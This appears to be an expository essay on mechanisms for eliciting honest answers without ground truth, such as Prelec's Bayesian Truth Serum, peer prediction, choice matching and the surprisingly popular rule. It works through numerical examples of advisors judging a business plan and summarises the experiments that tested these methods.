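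With α = 1, BTS scores sum to zero, so a whole panel can't profit by colluding, but part of it can profit at the expense of the rest. Suppose 20% of a large panel secretly agree to say no without reading the file and to predict 48% for "no". The other 80% are honest and don't know about the agreement. The share of "no" is now 36% if the plan is good and 60% if it is bad, both above what the honest advisors predicted. Each colluder scores about +0.20 on average, which earns $20, and each honest advisor loses about $5. If the honest advisors had known about the agreement and raised their predictions, the colluders would have lost about $6 each.

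### What everybody knows

A better design could not do without assumptions like Prelec's. Waggoner and Chen (2013) prove in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* that no mechanism can give participants a strict incentive to report truthfully if the designer knows nothing about them and places no restriction on what they may know. Even with such restrictions, almost all mechanisms have equilibria from which the designer learns nothing.

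Yet simple payments for agreement have produced useful data. In the ESP Game, two players see the same picture, type words that describe it, and score when they both type the same word. The game has labelled more than a hundred million images. Waggoner and Chen explain this success by showing that payments for agreement elicit the correct answer according to the players' *common knowledge*, which is what everyone knows, knows that everyone else knows, and so on.

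The loss from this can be large. Suppose a plan is sound, overpriced or illegal. One advisor can tell only whether it is sound, while a lawyer can tell which of the three it is. They have common knowledge of whether the plan is sound, so a payment for agreement will elicit that, but the lawyer has no incentive to report that the plan is illegal. Now suppose the lawyer can tell only whether the plan is illegal. Each advisor still knows something useful, but their only common knowledge is that the plan is one of the three, so the payment elicits nothing.

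The BTS can elicit private knowledge because it rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. This works only if Prelec's assumptions hold and the advisors settle on the honest equilibrium. Common knowledge can lead them to a different equilibrium. For example, if everyone knows that the client's chairman favours the plan, the advisors can all say yes and predict that everyone else will too.

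### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson made a broader criticism in *Surprising Popularity*, a 2017 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that the method works only if learning the truth is the easiest way for respondents to coordinate their answers. Someone who wants to predict what others will say may look up the truth because she expects them to do so too. But if they have an easier way to arrive at the same answer, they can use that instead. Respondents who can talk to each other can agree on an answer, and those who can't may be able to use a *Schelling point*, an answer that stands out so much that people choose it without communicating.

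Hanson gives the example of a question about a state's capital. Suppose the usual records name one city, but a few people know from the detailed legal history that the rightful capital is another. He says even these people have an incentive to name the usual city.

A reader of the blog replied that the usual answer would get the most votes but would not be surprisingly popular. This seems right for the BTS. Suppose 5% of respondents know the legal history and name the rightful capital. They predict that 5% will give that answer, and everyone else predicts 1%. The rightful capital then has an information score of +1.53, while the usual answer scores −0.04. The example is a valid objection to paying people for agreement, but under the BTS the few who know better gain by saying so, as long as they expect one another to do the same.

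The general objection still applies, because the respondents could choose a different equilibrium. If the advisors all base their answers on a clue that takes little effort to check, such as the length of the proposal, the client can't distinguish them from an honest panel whose signals concern the plan. Hanson also considers a client who runs the method every day. Repeating yesterday's answer would be safe, but it would give no group an advantage because everyone could do it. A group might do better by changing its answer each day according to some signal that all its members can see.

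Hanson suggests making it harder for respondents to coordinate. The client could pick people at random and at unexpected times, isolate them, demand quick answers and phrase the questions in unusual ways. She could prefer respondents who have personal reasons to tell the truth or who learned about the topic in different ways, and she could give each of them a different part of the question. Hanson says he doesn't know how well these tricks would work. He adds that people usually do the opposite and ask standard questions of experts who constantly talk to each other. He thinks this is because they want answers they can repeat without looking foolish, and he expects the method to be popular for producing such answers.

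Kong later designed a mechanism for several similar questions at once in which honesty is a dominant strategy. In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson calls this a substantial advance but thinks it has the same problem, even though a dominant strategy doesn't depend on coordination. The likely explanation is that "honesty" in these theorems means reporting whatever clue one has, and nothing forces respondents to look for a clue about the truth.

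Hanson's remedy is to include some "truth speakers" among the respondents and wait for their answers before paying the rest. Waggoner and Chen likewise suggest adding a trusted player to steer the others towards a good equilibrium. For example, one analyst might study the plan thoroughly, and the client might pay the other advisors partly for predicting that analyst's answer. This works only if the advisors expect the plan, not the chairman, to influence the analyst. The client must also be able to find such an analyst, and the method becomes more like a prediction market, where traders bet on an outcome that everyone will later observe.

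### An experiment on coordination

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, tested whether people find the uninformative equilibria. They ran what they describe as the first controlled online experiment on a peer prediction mechanism, in which workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk played a repeated multiplayer game in real time. The researchers couldn't observe the players' strategies, so they inferred them from the sequence of reports with a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for estimating unseen states that change over time.

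The players coordinated on uninformative equilibria. They didn't settle on the honest equilibrium, even in versions of the game where some of the uninformative equilibria were unattractive or did not exist. When the researchers removed the peer prediction payments, most players reported honestly throughout. Gao and colleagues conclude that such payments may do harm when honest reporting takes about as much effort as strategic reporting.

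The experiment tested peer prediction rather than the BTS, which removes the extra profit from giving identical answers. It also used a repeated game, so players could learn from earlier rounds what the others were likely to report. Advisors who separately answer a single question once can't do that. But the results weaken the argument that an equilibrium is harmless if it pays less than honesty, because the players did not settle on honesty even when some of the alternatives were undesirable. The results also suggest that a client whose advisors have no reason to lie should try a flat fee first.

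## What if the panel is small or its members start from different beliefs?

Prelec's theorem holds for very large panels, and his separate formula for finite groups can still reward dishonesty when a client consults only three advisors. In the running example, each pairwise comparison counts only the third advisor's vote, plus the imaginary yes and no from the smoothing. If the third advisor says yes, the share of "yes" is 2/3, slightly less than the 68.5% he predicted. If he says no, the share of "no" is 2/3, far more than the 41.4% he predicted. In both cases "yes" scores below zero and "no" scores above zero, so every advisor does best by saying no.

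The imaginary votes matter less as the panel grows. With these figures, an advisor who has favourable evidence and expects the others to be honest should say no on a panel of seven but yes on a panel of eight. With eight members, her truth margin is only about 0.01 per comparison, compared with 0.21 on a very large panel. If good plans persuaded only 60% of advisors instead of 80%, the panel would need fourteen members for her to say yes.

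The necessary panel size therefore depends on the prior, which the client doesn't know. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, complain that other researchers had discussed the BTS without mentioning this. In their example with three respondents, a respondent with a favourable signal expects a score of −0.45 if she reports it and +0.30 if she lies.

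### When the client knows the prior

Peer prediction works with as few as two advisors. In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004), a draft of their 2005 paper, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser have the client use the prior to turn each advisor's answer into a forecast of one colleague's answer.

In the running example, the client enters a forecast of 68.5% yes for an advisor who says yes and 58.6% for one who says no. An advisor with unfavourable evidence believes 58.6%, so she wants the client to enter that figure. Under the logarithmic rule she expects −0.678 if she says no and −0.700 if she says yes. The truth margin is about 0.02 for both types of advisor, a tenth of the margin under the BTS on a large panel. The client can multiply all the payments by ten, but this makes them vary more. Miller and colleagues suggest scoring each rater against several colleagues and paying her the average,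 which makes her payment depend less on luck.

A client with a long record could use it to estimate the prior. Miller and colleagues suggest sorting past products into nine types, from those that 10% of raters liked to those that 90% liked, and counting the products in each type. A company that has asked for advice on hundreds of similar plans could do the same, but it would have no record to use for an unusual plan.

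Jurca and Faltings (2011) prove in *Incentives for Answering Hypothetical Questions* that if the client doesn't know the prior, no payment based only on the respondents' answers can always make honesty strictly best.

Suppose the advisors on one panel start as if they had seen six yes votes and four no votes. An advisor who likes the plan counts her own opinion as another yes, which makes seven and four. On another panel, the advisors start with seven and three, and one who dislikes the plan also ends with seven and four. These two advisors have the same beliefs about their colleagues' votes, so any payment rule gives them the same expected payment for each answer. If one answer pays strictly more on average, it does so for both advisors, and one of them has to lie to earn the higher amount. The client therefore needs something besides the answers.

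### A truth serum for three advisors

Witkowski and Parkes's *robust Bayesian truth serum* asks for the same two things as the original, an answer and a prediction. It works for yes-or-no questions and any panel of at least three. To score an advisor, the client picks two of her colleagues, a *reference* and a *peer*, and follows these steps:

1. Take the reference's prediction y of the share of "yes".
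2. Let δ be the distance from y to 0 or to 1, whichever is nearer.
3. If the advisor said yes, raise the prediction to y + δ. If she said no, lower it to y − δ. The result is her *shadow prediction*.
4. Score the shadow prediction against the peer's answer. This is her information score.
5. Score her own prediction against the peer's answer. This is her prediction score.

Both scores use the quadratic rule, which gives a forecast of q a score of 2q − q² if the peer says yes and 1 − q² if he says no. The advisor never states the shadow prediction. The client scores one of two forecasts, depending on her answer.

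Suppose the reference has favourable evidence and predicts 68.5%. The shadow prediction is then 100% if the advisor says yes and 36.9% if she says no. If she knew the reference's evidence as well as her own, she would put the probability that the peer says yes at 71.6% if her evidence was favourable and 61.7% if it wasn't, and the reference's 68.5% lies between the two. If the reference has unfavourable evidence, he predicts 58.6%, which lies between her two possible estimates of 61.7% and 54.1%. With a common prior, the reference's prediction always lies between her two estimates, because adding her evidence to his raises the estimate if hers is favourable and lowers it if it isn't.

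The two possible shadow predictions are equally far from y, so the one on the same side of y as the advisor's belief is always closer to that belief. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who believes p and reports q loses (p − q)² on average, so she prefers the closer forecast even when both are far from what she believes. The logarithmic rule doesn't guarantee this. Here it would give an advisor who said yes a score of minus infinity whenever the peer said no, because her shadow prediction is 100%.

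The advisor doesn't actually know the reference's evidence, so she averages over the two cases:

| Advisor's evidence | Expected information score for "yes" | Expected information score for "no" | Truth margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.685 | 0.641 | 0.04 |
| Unfavourable | 0.586 | 0.666 | 0.08 |

Honest answers score higher on average than dishonest ones for both types of advisor, and the figures are the same for a panel of three or thirty. The margin between the two scores is the average of 4δ times the distance between the advisor's belief and the reference's prediction. In an earlier version, Witkowski and Parkes shifted the prediction only half as far, which would halve both margins.

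Every total lies between 0 and 2, so no advisor can owe money, and the client doesn't need the large deposits that the original BTS may require. But she pays a lot for a weak incentive. At $100 per point, an honest advisor earns about $145 on average, and lying about the plan lowers that by only $4 or $8. Reading the file instead of guessing raises an advisor's expected pay by about $3.

The robust version also brings back an incentive to collude, which the original avoids. If all the advisors say yes and predict 100%, each earns the maximum of 2, which is more than they would earn by answering honestly. Witkowski and Parkes offer a remedy for panels of four or more. The client sets a fixed budget, secretly leaves out one advisor at random, scores the others and gives the excluded advisor whatever remains. The panel's total payment is then always the same, so the advisors can't gain as a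 group by colluding.

### More than two answers

Shadow predictions work because a yes-or-no prediction can move only up or down. With three answers, the direction is no longer obvious. Goran Radanovic and Boi Faltings published an extension in 2013. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reports that it handles several answers with three or more respondents. *Making Crowds Wiser* (Tereick, 2021) states that the extension adds the condition that people who hold an opinion must expect it to be more common than people who hold any other opinion do.

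This sounds harmless, but it can fail for an answer in the middle. Suppose advisors can say yes, "only at half the price" or no, and that plans come in two equally common types:

| Type of plan | Yes | Half price | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Unpopular | 10% | 40% | 50% |

An advisor who prefers half price expects 35.7% of the panel to say half price. An advisor who would say no is more confident that the plan is unpopular, and expects 38.3% to say half price. The condition therefore fails even though the advisors share a prior and reason correctly.

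*Choice matching*, which Tereick developed with Jakša Cvitanić, Prelec and Blake Riley, can handle this case. Each advisor answers the question and predicts how the others will answer. Her pay is a weighted average of the score for her own prediction and the average score for the predictions of colleagues who gave the same answer as she did. She gets nothing unless her colleagues' replies include every possible answer.

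If an advisor expects like-minded colleagues to make the same prediction she would, she wants to be in their group because she believes their prediction is the best one. This holds whether she thinks her opinion is common or rare. The three types of advisor in the table only need to each make a different prediction, and they do. The proof scores her colleagues' predictions against the answers of everyone except her, so that her own vote doesn't affect the comparison.

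This is peer prediction, except that the client uses the predictions of other advisors who said no rather than calculating what an advisor who says no should predict. On a large panel with the logarithmic rule, the truth margin in the running example is again 0.02, multiplied by the weight on the colleagues' score.

Choice matching needs at least two more respondents than there are possible answers, so a yes-or-no question needs four, but the incentive on a panel that small is tiny. An advisor is paid only if her three colleagues disagree with each other, so she should predict what they will say in that case. They must then have split two to one, and her evidence barely changes her prediction. An advisor with favourable evidence expects 55.1% of them to say yes, and one with unfavourable evidence expects 52.0%. With equal weights and $100 per point, a lie costs about five or six cents. Honesty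 is still strictly best, as the theorem implies, but the difference is too small to matter to an advisor with any other concern.

The client should also add a constant to the scores. The usual quadratic and logarithmic scores are negative, so without a constant the panel would do better to leave one answer unused and collect zero.

Tereick points out that only some of the respondents need to make predictions, and that the second task needn't be a prediction. A firm testing a new product could ask people to rate it and then choose one of several existing products. Each person would receive either her own choice or the choice of someone who gave the same rating. This works if people with the same opinion of the new product tend to like the same existing ones. The prediction version has a weakness when one group is known to predict well. If the question is about people's occupations, for example,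 a respondent might claim to be a labour economist to share in the economists' scores.

In 2014, Radanovic and Faltings proposed another method, which penalises people who give the same answer but make different predictions. Tereick objects that this method has dishonest equilibria with higher rewards than the honest one.

*Bayesian markets*, which Aurélien Baillon introduced in 2017, return to yes-or-no questions and replace the percentage estimates with a trade. Suppose an asset pays $1 for every percentage point of the panel that says yes. An advisor with favourable evidence expects it to pay $68.50, and one with unfavourable evidence expects $58.60. The client sets a price of $63, at which advisors who said yes can buy and those who said no can sell. Honest advisors on both sides expect to gain. An advisor with unfavourable evidence who said yes could only buy, and would expect to lose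 $4.40. Advisors accept or refuse an offer, which is easier than estimating a percentage. The rule that nobody is paid if an answer is missing also comes from Baillon's design.

### Replacing the meta-question with a public record

*Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) replaces the question about others' answers with a published tally of earlier answers. An advisor earns 1/R if her answer matches that of a randomly chosen colleague, where R is her answer's share of the tally. Otherwise she earns nothing. A match on a rare answer therefore earns more than a match on a common one.

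Suppose the record of similar plans shows 65% yes and 35% no. Matching on "yes" pays 1/0.65 = 1.54, and matching on "no" pays 1/0.35 = 2.86. An advisor with unfavourable evidence expects 1.18 (0.414 × 2.86) if she says no and 0.90 (0.586 × 1.54) if she says yes. An advisor with favourable evidence expects 1.05 if she says yes and 0.90 if she says no. An advisor who hasn't read the file expects 1 for either answer, so the client can subtract 1 from every payment and pay nothing on average for a guess.

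Jurca and Faltings's impossibility result still applies, and the scheme avoids it only while the tally is close to the advisors' prior. In this example, both types do best by answering honestly if the published share of "yes" is between 58.6% and 68.5%. If the tally were 50%, a match would pay the same for either answer, and everyone would say yes.

Faltings and colleagues call such a lie "helpful" because it moves the tally towards what the advisors believe, and they become honest once it is close enough. This makes sense for a pollution map that receives readings all day, but a client who asks five people about one plan can't wait for the tally to settle.

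The scheme also needs an advisor's opinion to raise her estimate of how common her own answer is by a larger factor than it raises her estimate for any other answer. This fails for the advisor who prefers half price, whose opinion raises her estimate for "half price" from 35% to 35.7% but her estimate for "no" from 30% to 32.9%, so she would do better to say no. Advisors can also gain by colluding. If they all agree to say no, each earns 2.86, while honest advisors earn about 1.10 on average.

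In exchange, the peer truth serum relies on weaker assumptions about how advisors reason than most of the other methods. Advisors must share a prior, but two with the same opinion may revise their beliefs by different amounts. Choice matching and the original BTS assume that advisors with the same opinion make the same prediction.

### Advisors who start from different beliefs

The advisor in the earlier example gives the plan a 90% chance of being good before reading the file, while everyone else gives it 50%. After finding unfavourable evidence, she still gives it 78% and expects 73.5% of the panel to say yes.

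She lies under every method described so far. In peer prediction, the client would enter 58.6% for "no" and 68.5% for "yes", and the second figure is closer to her belief. Under choice matching, her colleagues supply the same two forecasts. In the Bayesian market, she says yes because she wants to buy the asset for $63. Under the peer truth serum, she expects more yes votes than the published 65%. Under the robust truth serum, she expects more yes votes than the reference predicted, whatever his evidence was, so she wants the shadow prediction to go up.

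The methods stop working at nearly the same prior. An advisor with unfavourable evidence starts to lie when her prior is above about 67% under the original BTS, 67.5% under peer prediction or choice matching with logarithmic scores on a large panel, and 71% under the robust and peer truth serums. Switching from the original BTS to one of the others can solve the small-panel problem, but it barely helps when members' priors differ.

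Choice matching still works when advisors' beliefs differ slightly. Tereick shows that advisors who share an opinion can make different predictions, as long as their predictions are closer to one another's than to those of advisors with other opinions. It is doubtful that real panels meet this condition. Lehmann reports that respondents in publicly available data often have very different priors, and that no study using the BTS has reported checking whether respondents' priors were the same.

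The check is simple for a yes-or-no question. If an advisor who says yes predicts a share y₁ and one who says no predicts y₀, a common prior implies that both initially expected a share of

y₀ / (1 − y₁ + y₀)

For predictions of 68.5% and 58.6%, this gives 65%. The client can repeat the calculation for every pair of advisors who disagree and see whether the results match. If the optimistic advisor says yes and predicts 73.5%, a pair that includes her gives 69%. Careless predictions could easily produce a difference that small, so the check would detect only large differences in priors.

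Another solution is to ask each advisor for a prediction twice, before and after she gets her information. Witkowski and Parkes developed this method in 2012. It works for yes-or-no questions with two or more people, and it needs no common prior. Before opening the file, the optimistic advisor predicts 77% yes. Unfavourable evidence lowers this to 73.5%, and favourable evidence would have raised it to 78.1%. The direction of the change reveals what she found, however optimistic she was at the start. The method suits a client who commissions a report, but not one who asks experts for opinions they already hold.

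### Asking several questions

The client can also replace the meta-question with similar questions about other plans. In a design that Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh published in 2013, an advisor earns a point if she and a colleague give the same answer about one plan, and loses a point if her answer about a second plan matches the colleague's answer about a third. The deduction measures how often the two would agree by chance.

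If the plans are independent and each follows the running example, two honest advisors agree 59% of the time about the same plan and 54.5% of the time about different plans. Each earns the difference, an average of 0.045 points. Advisors who always say yes earn nothing because they agree every time in both comparisons. Advisors who toss coins also earn nothing on average.

In 2016, Shnayder and colleagues extended the idea to questions with several possible answers by rewarding pairs of answers that occur together more often than by chance. In Kong's later version, honesty is a dominant strategy. Faltings and colleagues note that methods of this kind don't require a common prior, although most handle only two answers.

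An advisor who is equally optimistic about every plan does best by answering honestly. If she finds unfavourable evidence about one plan, she expects a colleague to say yes to it with a probability of 73.5%, compared with 77% for the other plans. Saying yes would lose her 0.035 points on average, and saying no would gain her the same amount. If she is optimistic about this plan alone and expects 65% yes for the others, she gains by saying yes, so she lies again. Advisors must therefore see the plans as alike, which is easier to arrange for product ratings than for a few major decisions.

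Repetition also increases the reward for a shared shortcut. Suppose half the plans are long, and the advisors say yes to the long ones and no to the rest without reading any of them. Two advisors then always give the same answer when judging the same plan, and give the same answer half the time when judging different plans. Each earns 0.5 points, eleven times as much as an honest advisor.

### Comparing the methods

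| Method | Smallest panel | What each advisor is asked | What the client must know | Strength of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BTS | Depends on the prior (8 and 14 in the examples) | Answer and prediction | The possible answers | Honesty is an equilibrium on a large enough panel |
| Peer prediction | 2 | Answer | The prior | Honesty is a strict equilibrium, but others may pay more |
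| Robust BTS | 3, with two answers | Answer and prediction | The possible answers | Honesty is a strict equilibrium for any common prior |
| Radanovic and Faltings's extension | 3 | Answer and prediction | That each opinion's holders expect it to be more common than others do | Honesty is an equilibrium if that condition holds |
| Choice matching | Number of answers plus 2 | Answer, and a prediction or other task | That every answer may occur | Honesty is a strict equilibrium, but the margin can be tiny |
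| Bayesian markets | A small panel can suffice, with two answers | Answer, and whether to trade | That both answers may occur | Honesty is an equilibrium with a common prior |
| Peer truth serum | 2 per round | Answer | A public tally close to the prior | Honesty is a strict equilibrium while the tally is close |
| Predictions before and after | 2, with two answers | Two predictions | When the advisor gets her information | Honesty is an equilibrium even if priors differ |
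| Several questions | 2 | Answers to several similar questions | That the questions are alike | From an equilibrium to a dominant strategy, depending on the version |

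## Can meta-questions show which answer is right when the majority is wrong?

The methods so far set each advisor's payment, but they don't determine whether the client should adopt the plan. Honest answers alone aren't enough to decide this. In the running example, an honest panel splits evenly over a bad plan, so a majority vote is no better than a coin toss.

The client can also use the same replies to judge which answer is right. She picks the answer whose actual share most exceeds its average predicted share. Prelec, Seung and McCoy call this the *surprisingly popular* answer in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). If the plan is bad, 50% of the panel says yes, but the advisors predicted 63.5% on average, so the rule correctly picks "no". If the plan is good, 80% say yes against an average prediction of 66.5%, so the rule correctly picks "yes".

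A client who trusts her advisors can pay them a flat fee and still use this rule. If she doesn't trust them, she also needs the BTS payments, because the rule is easy to manipulate. Suppose five of ten advisors say yes to a bad plan. If two of those five falsely predict that nobody will say yes, the average prediction falls from 63.5% to 49.8%, just below the actual 50%, so "yes" becomes surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues recommend the BTS for controversial questions, where respondents might try this. Its logarithmic prediction score makes a false prediction of 0% ruinous.

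### Philadelphia and Columbia

Prelec and colleagues asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but most respondents said yes, perhaps because they knew only that Philadelphia is a large and historic city. Those who said yes expected almost everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be outnumbered. The average prediction for "yes" was therefore very high, and the actual share fell short of it, which made "no" the surprisingly popular answer. Most people also said yes when asked whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. This time "yes" did better than predicted, so the surprisingly popular answer was also the majority's. In MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*, Prelec puts the argument roughly as "people who expect to be in the minority deserve some extra attention."

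One might hope to get the same result by giving confident people more weight. That failed for Philadelphia, where the two groups were about equally confident. To show that no other formula based on votes and confidence would do better, Prelec and colleagues constructed a model of each question. The respondents in it know how many people would say yes if "yes" were right and if "no" were right, but not which is the case:

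| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Initial probability of "yes" | 58.3% | 33.3% |
| Share saying yes if "yes" is right | 95.2% | 66.7% |
| Share saying yes if "no" is right | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| Right answer | No | Yes |
| **Actual share saying yes** | **66.7%** | **66.7%** |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Share of "yes" predicted by those who say yes | 85.7% | 50.0% |
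| Share of "yes" predicted by those who say no | 71.4% | 25.0% |
| **Average predicted share of "yes"** | **81.0%** | **41.7%** |

The votes and confidences are identical in the two columns. Following the majority and weighting each vote by its confidence both give "yes" for each question. Trusting the more confident group gives "no" both times, and averaging everyone's probability of "yes" gives 50% both times. Any formula that uses only votes and confidences must treat the two questions alike, although their right answers differ, so distinguishing them requires the predictions.

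Prelec and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Whatever votes and confidences a client sees, some prior would make any given answer the right one. For example, the members of the panel that splits evenly over a bad plan would have the same confidence in their answers if only 39% of plans were good, and if advisors found favourable evidence for 50% of good plans and 20% of bad ones. But an even split would then mean that the plan is good. The client could tell the two cases apart by the average predicted share of "yes", which would be 33.5% in this case and 63.5% in the original one.

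### Why the rule works with two answers

The theorem for two answers assumes a very large panel of people who share a prior and reason correctly. Under these assumptions, the panel will on average underestimate how many people give the right answer, unless everyone gives it.

The proof has two steps. First, an answer gets more votes when it is right than it would if it were wrong. People who vote for an answer think it more probable than people who don't, so a vote for it is evidence in its favour. By Bayes' rule,

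share of votes if right / share of votes if wrong = odds its voters give it / odds before any evidence

In the Philadelphia model, the initial odds that "no" is right are 5 to 7, and people who vote "no" put the odds at 5 to 1, which is seven times higher. The share of people voting "no" is also seven times higher when "no" is right (33.3%) than when it is wrong (4.8%).

Second, a respondent who doesn't know which answer is right predicts a weighted average of the two possible shares. The actual share for the right answer is the higher of the two. Nobody predicts more than that, and anyone with doubts predicts less, so the average prediction is too low. The average is still too low if people take a common shortcut and predict the share for whichever case they think more likely. Those who are right then predict accurately, but those who are wrong predict too little support for the right answer.

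This theorem assumes more than the one behind the BTS. It requires signals to be independent given the right answer, whereas the BTS requires them to be independent given a "state" that could be any description of opinion on the panel. Suppose all the advisors rely on a market survey that is flawed one time in ten, and that a flawed survey makes good plans look bad and bad plans look good. In the running example, the advisors' predictions stay the same. But when the survey is flawed, 80% of them favour a bad plan, and the rule endorses it. Prelec and colleagues claim only that the rule finds the best answer given the available evidence, and they suggest wording questions accordingly ("Given current evidence, is it more likely or not that..."). The rule also requires respondents to answer from evidence about the question, and Hanson doubted that they do.

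### The experiments

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on questions whose answers they knew:

| Subject | Respondents | Questions | Errors avoided relative to majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 51 MIT business students, 32 Princeton students and 33 people at MIT | 50 for each group | 48% |
| General knowledge | 39 Mechanical Turk workers | 80 | 14% |
| Skin lesions, benign or malignant | 25 dermatologists | 80 | Not given separately |
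| Artworks, above or below $30,000 | 20 art professionals and 20 MIT graduate students | 90 for each group | Not given separately |
| All | | 490 | 21.3% |

These percentages are shares of the majority's errors. On the 290 questions for which the paper counts a measure of confidence, the rule made 35.8% fewer errors than majority vote, 24.2% fewer than a confidence-weighted vote and 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence. The last difference was not statistically significant. (The three studies that the paper lists as measuring confidence contain only 210 questions, and it doesn't explain the larger figure.)

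The rule corrects for shared knowledge, which a majority vote counts once for every voter. In the art-price example, everyone knows that expensive artworks are rare, so a person who doesn't recognise a piece sensibly guesses low. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of calling it expensive, but the majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. Professionals who guessed low predicted that 14% of their colleagues would guess high. With predictions like these, the rule needed only about 25% of the votes to call a work expensive.

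The rule did worst on general knowledge, although Prelec and colleagues had chosen those questions so that the majority would be wrong about half the time. For 81% of these questions, the average prediction was between 40% and 60%, compared with 22% of questions in the other studies. If people have no idea what others think and predict 50%, the surprisingly popular answer is the majority's. Baillon, who proposed Bayesian markets, warned about this case in MIT News.

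Suppose 30% of a panel knows that the right answer is "no" and predicts that 70% will say "yes". The other 70% wrongly say "yes". If this majority predicts that 90% will say "yes", the average prediction is 84% and the rule picks "no". If the majority predicts 50% because they haven't thought about it, the average is 56% and the rule picks "yes". The rule can overturn a mistaken majority only if its members realise how many others will share their answer.

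The questions about state capitals and general knowledge gave the rule unusually many chances to improve on the majority. Every statement about a capital named the state's largest city, which is a tempting wrong answer. A client whose panels are usually right has less to gain from the rule. In simulations with ideal respondents, individuals were right 75% of the time and majorities 86%. The rule was almost always right on large panels, but with 30 respondents and 50 questions, its advantage was statistically significant in only about 40% of the simulated studies.

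### More than two answers

With three or more answers, several can be more popular than predicted, and the right one may not be among them. Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, construct an example. Suppose the client asks which of three plans is best, and each advisor names the one she thinks most likely. If A is in fact the best plan, their figures imply:

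| Advisor's choice | Her probability that A is best | B is best | C is best | Actual share | Average predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 21% | 39% | 31.0% | 33.3% |
| B | 45% | 54% | 1% | 34.9% | 33.6% |
| C | 44% | 6% | 50% | 34.1% | 33.1% |

Plan B is the surprisingly popular answer, and A is less popular than predicted, because the advisors who choose A are less convinced of their answer than those who choose B or C.

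Prelec and colleagues have a different rule for questions with several possible answers. The client divides each answer's actual share by the share that advisors expected before they had any evidence, which she can work out from their predictions. The answer with the highest ratio is right, provided that the people who choose each answer give it a higher probability than anyone else does. Plan A violates that condition, and this rule also picks B.

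Chen and colleagues avoid the condition by asking about *higher-order beliefs*, meaning beliefs about other people's beliefs. Each advisor states her probabilities, and at least some also predict the panel's average probabilities. The client uses these replies to work out what the average would be if each possible answer were correct, then checks which result matches the actual average.

In the running example, an advisor with favourable evidence gives the plan a 61.5% chance of being good and expects the panel's average to be 51.1%. One with unfavourable evidence gives it 28.6% and expects 47.9%. Let G be the average if the plan is good and B the average if it is bad. Each advisor's expectation weights G and B by her own probabilities:

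0.615 G + 0.385 B = 0.511

0.286 G + 0.714 B = 0.479

The solution is G = 54.9% and B = 45.1%. If the panel's actual average is 45.1%, the plan is bad. The client didn't need to know the prior to find G and B, only the answers of two advisors with different beliefs. With three possible answers, she needs three advisors whose beliefs differ enough for the equations to have a single solution. In the example with three plans, the method correctly identifies A because the panel's average probabilities differ depending on which plan is best.

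The method needs a large panel in which most members have independent evidence. Chen and colleagues say it would be unsuitable for political questions on which everyone follows the same few news sources. It still works when advisors make mistakes about what others believe, if the client averages the replies of large groups. The panel may even be biased, as long as the errors don't depend on the advisors' own beliefs and the average errors in G and B add up to less than the gap between G and B, which is 9.9 percentage points here.

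### A test on questions few people could answer

Chen and colleagues tried both approaches on the prices of NFTs, digital collectibles whose ownership is recorded on a blockchain. They recruited 199 participants at the National University of Singapore and showed each one 10 NFTs from a set of 20. The participants assigned probabilities to four price ranges and estimated the group's average probabilities. The researchers also gave them a short quiz about NFTs and used the results to reduce the effect of noise in the reported beliefs.

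The surprisingly popular rule was tested only on whether each of the 20 NFTs cost more or less than 7,500 Singapore dollars. It was right for 10, while always guessing "less" would have been right for 11. The new method was right for 12, but the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. The new method was also used to predict each NFT's exact price range. It was right for 5 NFTs, compared with 3 for choosing the range to which participants gave the highest average probability. It wrongly classified all four of the most expensive NFTs as cheap.

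Chen and colleagues attribute the weak performance of the surprisingly popular rule to the number of price ranges. A simpler explanation is that few participants knew much about the prices, in which case their predictions couldn't help identify the right answer. For 16 of the 20 NFTs, the difference between the actual and predicted averages was too small to distinguish from chance, although about 100 people had judged each one. Chen and colleagues' method also had the advantage of the quiz, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of asking about average beliefs.

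Other researchers have adapted the idea more successfully. Chen and colleagues mention modifications by Wilkening, Martinie and Howe that outperformed the original rule in experiments. One of these modifications gives more weight to forecasters with more informative signals. In *Machine Truth Serum*, Luo and Liu (2019) applied the rule to groups of machine-learning classifiers. A classifier can't answer a meta-question, so they trained a second model for each one to predict how many of the other classifiers would agree with it. They report better results than majority voting on real-world datasets. The language models discussed later can answer the meta-question themselves.

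### Paying for honest beliefs

Chen and colleagues also outline a way to pay for honest replies. The client pays every advisor using a proper scoring rule. She scores those who forecast the panel's average against that average, which she will observe. She scores the rest against the answer that the method identifies, as if it were an observed outcome. If the other advisors on a large panel are honest, the method finds the right answer and no single advisor can change the result, so each does best by reporting her true probabilities.

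Under the logarithmic rule, an advisor with unfavourable evidence loses 0.22 points on average if she reports the probabilities of an advisor with favourable evidence. She would lose the same amount under the BTS at α = 1 if she gave both that advisor's answer and prediction. On a large honest panel, both schemes reward the probability an advisor gave to the truth. Honesty is again only an equilibrium, because the method may identify the wrong answer if the other advisors lie.

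### Ranking the advisors

A client may also want to know which advisors to consult again. If the panel is large and everyone answers honestly, BTS scores at α = 1 rank the advisors by the probability each gave to the true state, so she can choose among them without learning whether the plans were good.

A single question is a poor basis for this. When a plan is good, a fifth of the advisors who read the file carefully find misleading evidence and come last. In the running example, an advisor who reads every file scores higher on 65% of questions than one who reads none, always says yes and always predicts 65%. Over ten questions, the reader's total is higher about 72% of the time. The client would need roughly 70 questions to raise that to 95%, and few clients ask the same panel about that many similar plans.

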